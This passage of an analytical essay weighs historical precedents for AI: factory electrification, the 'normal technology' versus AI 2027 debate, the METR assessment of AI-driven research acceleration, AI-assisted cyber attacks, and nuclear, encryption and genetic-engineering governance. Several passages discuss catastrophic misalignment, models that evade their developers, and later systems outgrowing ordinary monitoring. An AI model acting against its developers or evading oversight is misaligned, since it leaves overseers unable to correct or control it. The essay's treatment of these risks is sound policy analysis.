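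Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half of it until about 1920. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why productivity was growing disappointingly slowly even though companies were buying a great many computers.

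In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. These factories were several storeys high, with the machines crowded around the shafts. Owners who switched to electricity at first mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarises David's finding that this swap gained almost nothing. The gain came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Without the overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. But few owners would pull down a sound factory to get one, and managers had to learn by trial and error how to run the new kind. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration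 to the spread of electric motors.

Kapoor and Narayanan see similar obstacles for AI. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test before use. Epic, a medical records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of experience on real roads because the danger of crashes limits how fast anyone can expand the trials.

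Only some of the causes of the factory delay apply to AI. Factory owners waited for old buildings to wear out and for power companies to reach them, whereas someone who wants to use a chatbot for office work already has the computer and the connection. But managers still have to learn how to reorganise work around the new tool, and that took a long time with electricity even where motors were easy to get. The dynamo is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but a much weaker reason to expect one of forty years. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) cautioned that his comparison would have "many limitations" if people took it very literally.

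Other technologies had different delays. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025), found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. The delays of sixty years for steam, forty for dynamos and 25 for microprocessors look like a trend, which could be extended to predict a short wait for AI. But the trend depends on the starting dates. If we count from the first commercial computers, in the early 1950s, computers took longer than dynamos. The delay is still decades in every case, which is all that Kapoor and Narayanan claim, though their forecast is based on very few cases.

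### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the phrase "outside view". Two weeks before Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay, the group released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group's members dispute six of the essay's claims.

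The group first disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. A hospital buying a sepsis tool is among the most careful buyers, and the group expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI spreads. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers were using AI to help write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. A language model fits into a job much as a human assistant does, so people started using it, often against company policy.

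The group adds that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI, and already use their latest models in their own research. If the big changes begin in these companies, it hardly matters how long other businesses, such as furniture factories, take to reorganise.

The second claim is that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars have needed two decades to learn to drive, but a teenager learns in a few months. The group therefore treats slow learning as a weakness of present systems, which later ones may not share. A reader who teaches motorcycle riding objected that learners already have much of the skill in their bodies, and steer left to turn right, for instance, without anyone telling them to. That may well be true, but it would only mean that machines start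 further behind.

The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which a better AI model does better AI research, which produces a still better model, and so on. In 2025 the group expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to take on a gradually increasing share of AI research, with no single moment when the loop closes. The group agrees that there need not be such a moment, but compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual if you look at it a millimetre at a time but still dangerously steep.

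People have used technologies to improve those same technologies before. Machinists used lathes to make better lathes, and engineers have long designed computer chips on computers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, class generative AI as a general-purpose technology and also as one of the "inventions of methods of invention", like the compound microscope. In the earlier cases people still did most of the thinking, so the pace of improvement depended on them. A technology that could improve itself without waiting for people would be new, and we can't tell from the lathe or the microscope how fast it would improve.

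The group's other replies are mostly about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan think "superintelligence" is a muddled idea because intelligence has no single scale. The group answers that size has no single scale either, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Kapoor and Narayanan also think people can control AI through audits, monitoring and ordinary security, much as email filters stop fraud without restricting who may write an email. The group accepts that this will work in the early stages, but it compares later systems to a hostile intelligence agency, which ordinary security would not keep out. Organisations that face such opponents work hard to ensure their own agents are loyal, and the group wants developers to do the same with AI.

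Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. The group worries that policymakers will take this as permission to ignore the danger, and it recalls an article that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in early March 2020. Cowen described "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes from the new coronavirus unlikely because most of the world changes slowly, and "growthers", who extrapolated the infection curve and expected a pandemic. The growthers were right, and unlike the American officials of 1976, they could see the disease spreading. The group admits that it picked a warning that came true, and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as one that didn't. For AI, the closest equivalent to the infection curve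 would be a measured acceleration in AI research.

The last dispute is about preparing early. Kapoor and Narayanan write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They think the same about whatever comes after the advanced AI they describe. The group replies that people regularly regret preparing too late, as with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Both comparisons are sound, but AI seems closer to the antibiotic case. Alexander Fleming warned about resistance in 1945, when penicillin was new, and AI researchers can likewise describe the danger now and look for early signs of it.

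### What would tell the forecasts apart

In September 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. They think the AI Futures Project mistook what the disagreement was about. They give self-improvement less weight because a better model can't remove obstacles outside the model, such as regulations and people's habits. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

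They dispute the adoption figures as well. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on who uses it, how much, and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Surveys by the American Medical Association found that the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024. The AI Futures Project's figure is 76%, but the gap probably has more to do with what each survey counted as use than with what doctors were doing.

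It is hard to think of news that would count against their forecast. They told readers not to take a disappointing new model as support for it or a breakthrough as a reason to doubt it, because they predict slow effects however good the models get. This is consistent, but the decisive evidence will take decades to arrive, and governments have to make decisions now. They seem aware of the problem, since they are building tests meant to give early warning when AI agents become capable of large effects. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* mentions a sharper test, which is that Narayanan would change his view if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

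The two men ran a relevant experiment with 15 colleagues. In April 2026 they reported that they had asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant completing the forms and going through review. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. It made two mistakes, one of which required a person to step in: it forgot where to find the login details, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. This is impressive for a single task, but most people would not yet trust their affairs to an assistant that invents information.

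Kapoor and Narayanan also explain in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without accepting the other, as a well-known journalist did eight months later.

### Why slow adoption doesn't settle the risks

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI. He listed what is normal for a new technology, including investment bubbles, jobs lost and created, a chaotic period before safety rules catch up, and contests between attack and defence, like those between locks and lockpicks. He found that the economic evidence mostly fitted this pattern. But he disagreed with the essay's reassuring view of risk, because AI might come to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

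Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later. They took Thompson to be arguing that AI's dangers, some of them unforeseen even by its developers, justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They prefer to strengthen society's defences. They explained that their view of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and had never depended on slow adoption. They granted that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

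This concession limits what we can infer from the dynamo. Electrification took decades to change the economy because thousands of factories had to change first. A harm that one person with a laptop can cause has no such delay, and neither does a loss of control that begins inside an AI company, which can put its newest model to work at once. The slow spread of earlier technologies is a fair answer to someone who expects mass unemployment next year, but offering it to someone worried about a computer attack or a model that evades its developers disarms their concern without answering it.

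Some kinds of misuse do have slow steps, though different ones. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to act on those steps now, for example by improving the screening of orders to synthetic biology companies. These obstacles are a much better reason for calm about a particular weapon than the history of factories, and we can check whether AI is removing them.

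For computer attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better precedent in fuzzers, programs that feed enormous numbers of inputs into software to find the ones that make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match, and anybody can download them. Both attackers and defenders could use them, but defenders know their own systems better and can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Fuzzers became standard defensive tools without governments restricting them.

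The fuzzer is a close precedent for AI that finds software flaws, but it helped because defenders ran it and fixed what it found. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also recall a period in the early days of the internet when attackers were far ahead, and a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government help with security could plausibly have reduced the damage.

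### The evidence up to December 2026

Evidence separates two forecasts only if they lead us to expect different things, and on some points these two don't differ much yet.

| Evidence | What the "normal" forecast leads us to expect | What the "abnormal" forecast leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Many people try it soon, but deep use grows slowly | Fast and deepening use, above all inside AI companies |
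| Jobs and productivity | Gradual change over decades | Modest change at first, then very rapid change once AI improves itself |
| Pace of AI research | A gradual speed-up that matters little elsewhere | A speed-up that feeds on itself |
| Attacks using AI | Mostly familiar attacks, which stronger ordinary defences can stop | Ordinary defences that work at first and later fail |

The forecast that AI will not be a normal technology does better when judged by how quickly people started using it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and personal computers 20% after three. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted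 for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The 2024 figures on depth of use therefore fit their forecast better.

Growth in spending on AI has since weakened the objection. Todd (2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Customers don't usually pay sharply rising sums for something they hardly use. Much of this money may come from a fairly small number of heavy users, such as programmers, so it doesn't show that most offices have reorganised their work. But it does suggest that some users have already gone well beyond occasional experiments with AI.

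The employment figures support Kapoor and Narayanan. Thompson reported in May 2026 that US economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whose work many people had expected AI to take over. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet fully do any job that existed in 2022. But Kapoor and Narayanan themselves had noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, and a good national average can hide a disaster in one trade, as it did for the handloom weavers.

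These figures don't help much in deciding which forecast is right, however. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive changes to start inside AI companies, so its forecast is also consistent with an ordinary labour market in mid-2026. The figures are strong evidence against any prediction of mass unemployment by then.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given METR about 11 weeks of access to its internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast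 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considered these quick, informal estimates very weak evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

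Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

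Even so, this is the best evidence for the abnormal forecast. In his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz places the findings several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He adds that many researchers, including METR's own team, had expected less. The findings are also hard to reconcile with the claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. The field had still not reached that point by October 2026, since Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. But METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own, and it saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident about that.

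Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly answer that faster research does not mean faster diffusion. That answer still holds for jobs, but not for a danger that begins inside an AI company. According to their own footnote, a step towards self-improvement also makes it more likely that they are wrong.

On cyber attacks, both sides can find support in the work of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the centre's annual review, published on 3 November 2026. In the year to the end of August, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 80 were nationally significant. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected many more, though "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed old weaknesses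 that attackers can now find and exploit on an enormous scale.

Later that month the centre announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, just after the period covered by the review. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) explains that attackers had combined software for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers. They broke into some systems and knocked some services offline. None of the weaknesses they used was new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that a flaw that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, and that the centre now considers basic security practices even more important.

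Kapoor and Narayanan were right that ordinary defences would still work against attacks like these, but Thompson was also right not to take comfort from slow adoption, because the attackers adopted the tools within months of their release. Defenders could download the same tools, as they could with fuzzers, and some have already benefited from AI. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a pilot project in which advanced AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code. It also reports the centre's warning that the gap is widening between organisations that use AI to strengthen their defences and those whose security is weak. How much damage the attacks do will depend on how quickly the weaker organisations catch up, and the slow spread of the electric motor is a discouraging precedent for that.

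## Borrowing rules and institutions from an earlier technology

Governments have to write rules for AI before they know which forecast of it is right, and they often borrow from the rules for an earlier technology. They can sensibly borrow a rule even from a very different technology, as Senator Graham wanted to do with reactor licences, but only if whatever made the rule work there is also available for AI.

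Surgical teams borrowed the pilot's checklist because both kinds of crew forget routine steps when they are busy, though surgery is otherwise not much like flying. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after operations had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that started using a checklist. A larger study found no significant fall when hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists. Surgery resembled flying equally in both studies, so the resemblance can't explain the different results. Differences in how seriously staff used the checklist probably explain some of the gap.

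### What scholars take from nuclear history

People who propose rules for catastrophic risks from AI borrow mostly from nuclear technology. To find out what they do with it, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA". A work qualified if it was mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history or theory. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case, and works that recommended nothing. She sorted the 43 that remained by the problem their authors wanted to solve:

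- how people handle a powerful technology in its uncertain early years
- rivalry and security between states
- international institutions and treaties
- safety rules within one country

Most critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point to differences between the two. Hatz accepts the differences but finds that scholars use the comparison for three purposes that don't require a close likeness. Some want a vocabulary for strategy. During the Cold War, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return, which strategists called mutual assured destruction. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this to "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries hold back from rushing to build superintelligence because their rivals could attack the infrastructure it runs on.

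Others look to precedent for warnings about what fails. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, and found that Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite very tight security. He concludes that an AI developer should not delay safety research in the hope of a long, secret lead, because rivals would be close behind. Scholars also cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that equally bold ones about AI deserve a hearing.

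Few people who think nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI could have entered Hatz's sample, because they rarely write papers that draw lessons from it. She therefore shows only how people who find the comparison useful apply it, but whether their lessons are right depends on what happened in the 1940s and 1950s.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world could control atomic energy. Its scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a new UN authority to own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant, and spread the plants among several countries so that none would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi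 and Dafoe, 2021), the people who drew up the plan sincerely believed it could work.

President Harry Truman gave the job of presenting an American proposal to Bernard Baruch, a financier who was acceptable to Congress and who refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that Williams (2005) recalls in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. ("Quick" is an old word for living.)

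Baruch made the plan tougher. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself from punishment, which might include an atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium first, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and the Americans were asking to see both before they decided whether to go on playing.

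Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

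According to Hatz, one lesson scholars draw from this is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The card game supports this. But Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which sites to attack. Many American officials thought the Soviet Union was years from having a bomb and saw no hurry. A fairer plan would probably have failed too, so drafters of an AI treaty should treat fairness as necessary but not sufficient.

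Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, concludes from the Baruch Plan that the best people can negotiate "in the best faith" and still get nowhere. That may well be true, but the plan is poor evidence for it, because by the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

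The blogger also suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more practical than a single world monopoly, and later events support this. The sponsors of *The Baruch Plan*, an early-1970s study for the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, hoped that the plan's history would help negotiators prepare for a second round of talks with the Soviet Union on long-range weapons. The agreements of that decade were much more modest than Baruch's proposal. They limited missile launchers, which each side could count from its own satellites without sending anyone onto the other's soil.

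Zaidi and Dafoe advise against relying on the outcome of a single case, because one large shock could have changed it. They find it more useful to study how people behaved during the events. In January 1946, for instance, American military planners drew up a war plan that assumed 196 atomic bombs. The country had about seven, but the number was so secret that the planners didn't know it. A government that keeps its most advanced AI systems equally secret could confuse its own officials in the same way, since this effect of secrecy doesn't depend on the technology.

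### Seventeen years to the first inspection

Altman was right that governments had created an inspectorate when he told the senators "we've done it before with the IAEA", but it took them a long time. The arms control expert Kelsey Davenport describes the process in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (2022), a review of Röhrlich's book on the agency. In 1945 the American, British and Canadian governments raised the idea of "safeguards", checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, in a speech that did not mention safeguards. The IAEA opened in 1957, hired its first inspector in 1959 and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

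Even then inspectors could check only the items listed in each agreement. Checks on a country's whole nuclear programme came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the agency published its guidelines for those checks in 1972. VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace* (2023), a Vienna research centre's summary of a talk by Röhrlich, adds that disputes among the founders were more between rich and poor countries than between East and West. Many newly independent states thought foreign inspections resembled the imperial rule they had just escaped, but they accepted controls in return for access to nuclear technology.

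The system has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The RAND researcher Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that only ten countries have ever had them, and that South Africa gave its weapons up. The treaty and export controls contributed to this as well as the IAEA. Davenport describes how Iraq and North Korea exploited gaps in the IAEA's powers, and how governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that countries are still free to refuse.

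The IAEA was possible because it had a benefit to offer countries that accepted inspection, and because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. That common interest grew stronger after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led them into nuclear war. A similar agency for AI would need something like these two conditions.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often say that the destruction of Hiroshima in 1945 gave governments a common fear, and that AI has had no comparable event. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to claim that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. They took more than a decade to set up any international nuclear authority, and some leading figures believed the spread could not be prevented. Hiroshima helped get the 1946 proposals for international control taken seriously, but it also led Stalin to speed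 up the Soviet bomb programme. People who expect an AI disaster to make governments more cautious should therefore expect it to make some of them want the technology more.

Röhrlich also thinks Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks and to turn public attention from bombs to peaceful uses. That makes the agency an awkward model, even though he also wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons. The agency may have reassured people well before it could inspect anything, since two years after its founding it had one newly hired inspector. An "IAEA for AI" could easily reassure people too early in the same way, because people who hear that governments have solved this kind of problem before may stop worrying.

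### Software, private companies and chips

Critics rightly point out that AI differs from nuclear technology. Bomb-makers need rare physical materials, while an AI model is software that anyone holding it can copy. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, but private companies lead the development of AI. People also disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than about how dangerous nuclear weapons are.

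Kapoor and Narayanan go further in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, and describe nuclear weapons as an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The builders of the first atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and its use helped end the war quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, expect AGI to arrive without a clear threshold and to affect the economy only as people and businesses adopt it. They blame the nuclear comparison for harmful policies and wrong predictions, such as the belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. Many people who thought this way were surprised in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly caught up with its American rivals.

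This is a good argument against treating AGI as a finish line. It also shows a difficulty for any treaty, since other countries can detect a nuclear test but have no similar way to notice that a model has become dangerous. But the surprise over DeepSeek seems to come from a poor memory of nuclear history. In the 1940s, much of the American public believed the country had an "atomic secret", though scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public. Many officials expected to stay ahead for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did. Someone who knew this would have expected ideas about AI to spread quickly too.

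The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology is also less clear than critics suggest when they contrast it with AI, where they see no clear line. According to Röhrlich, most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was. Governments had to negotiate it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

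A difference between two technologies counts against a lesson from the earlier one only if the lesson depends on the feature that differs. Software is easy to copy, which is a serious objection to a plan for counting AI models as inspectors count fuel rods. But the lesson of Wallace's card game, that a country won't reveal its secrets to a rival that gives up nothing until the end, doesn't depend on how easily the technology can be copied. Dismissing the Baruch Plan as irrelevant because AI is software would therefore discard a sound warning.

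Supporters of the comparison can partly answer the problem of copying, because developers still need scarce chips to train the most powerful models. Hatz reports two arguments that build on this. Girish Sastry and colleagues think governments can control chips much as they control uranium, since chips, unlike software, are physical objects. Mauricio Baker studied how governments verified nuclear arms agreements and concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable if people develop the methods in advance.

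Sastry and colleagues also explain the limits of the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy the model without training it again, whereas enriched uranium can't be copied. Inspectors who track chips could therefore help control the making of new models, but they would have much less control over models already in circulation. Even their control over new models depends on dangerous models continuing to need special hardware.

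### Choosing the precedent picks the policy

Nuclear technology is only one of the precedents that people propose. Vermeer compares four, which he chose partly because influential people were already recommending similar rules for AI. He matches them with different kinds of AI that may develop:

| Past case | What people did | How it went | Which AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Governments agreed to control materials, tests and missiles | Nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945, though the risk remains | Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track |
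| The internet | The US government funded it early on and left the standards to engineers and companies | It grew quickly, but governments have sometimes been unable to protect their own interests | AI that poses little risk |
| Encryption | The US government restricted exports of strong products | Determined users got them anyway, and security suffered | Mostly a warning against relying on controls over software |
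| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused risky experiments and agreed on safety rules | The pause held in the 1970s, but later agreements were weaker | Dangerous AI that is cheap to build |

The encryption case is the most discouraging. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, as a munition. American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors, and engineers deliberately built weak versions into standards so that products could be exported. Some of those weaknesses remained long after officials dropped most of the restrictions. In 2023 researchers found flaws linked to this practice in a radio system that emergency services use around the world.

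Advocates of a pause in AI development often prefer the genetic engineering case. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that altered microbes might give people cancer. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and every academic and industrial laboratory reportedly kept to the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that the work could continue under specific restrictions.

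Vermeer thinks Asilomar worked because the researchers were a fairly small group who agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. Those conditions no longer held by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful AI models, and AI companies ignored it, including some whose leaders had signed. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether competing companies will do the same.

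The table also shows how easily the choice of precedent can determine the conclusion in advance. Anyone who starts with the internet has more or less assumed that AI is safe enough for engineers and companies to manage, while starting with the bomb assumes the opposite. Vermeer avoids this by stating the assumptions and making his advice conditional on them, though this makes it less helpful to an official who has to act before knowing which conditions hold.

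A single model can also belong in more than one row. Training it may be expensive and require chips that inspectors can count, which makes the nuclear case useful. If the company then releases the weights, the encryption case becomes the better guide, because people can share the model as they shared encryption software. A government that borrows only from nuclear history may be poorly prepared for the release, even if it prepared well for the training.

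### What the proposals of late 2026 borrow

OpenAI's leaders have cited different precedents for different purposes. In 2023 they wanted an inspection authority like the IAEA. In November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*, the company called for international cooperation similar to building codes or cybersecurity standards. These suggest a very different policy, since local officials usually enforce building codes and many cybersecurity standards are voluntary. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again cited the IAEA. Two months later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) compared AI to steam engines and electricity when discussing its benefits.

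On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Neither People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* nor Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* mentions any earlier treaty or agency as the model for the proposal.

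One advantage of the essay citing no precedent is that it doesn't reassure readers with "we've done it before." But the arguments of 1946 would have been useful, because they dealt with questions the essay leaves open. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them, and that they give governments no specific role. The proposed measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI calculates its figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

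OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September to work on safety, and its leaders argue that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. American and Soviet officials were similarly uncertain about each other's laboratories, which is why they argued so long about inspection. A common standard of measurement would help companies only if someone they all trust could take the measurements.

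British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how the risks are managed, and the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good. The announcement does not name an earlier treaty as the source of these guardrails.

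Burnham's timetable is short by the standards of the IAEA. He hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which may still be too late. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports Jakub Pachocki's warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham himself has said the world can't wait for the summit.

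The most important governments do not agree about the danger either, and this is where the nuclear precedent is most discouraging. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That month he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and it relies on the industry to regulate itself, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Gromyko similarly proposed that each country punish its own offenders, and American officials would not trust the Soviet Union on those terms.

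The United Nations has borrowed from a different institution. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* describes the UN's new scientific panel on AI as similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. Such a panel could help countries agree on how dangerous AI is, and without that agreement they are unlikely to accept inspectors. But the climate panel cannot inspect or close a power station, so creating a similar panel for AI is no reason to think that anyone can stop a dangerous model.

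## Myths and fiction used as precedents

Besides real precedents such as the IAEA and the Baruch Plan, people judge AI by events that never happened, as Senator Blumenthal did with Pandora's box and Senator Booker did with the genie. Some old stories have been surprisingly useful in thinking about AI.

A story can show how one thing leads to another, but not how often it does. In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, false alarms wear away a village's trust, and hospital engineers worry about the same effect when monitors beep too often. But the events in a fable are chosen to suit the story, so finding out how many hospital alarms are false, or how often nurses stop responding, requires counting them in hospitals.

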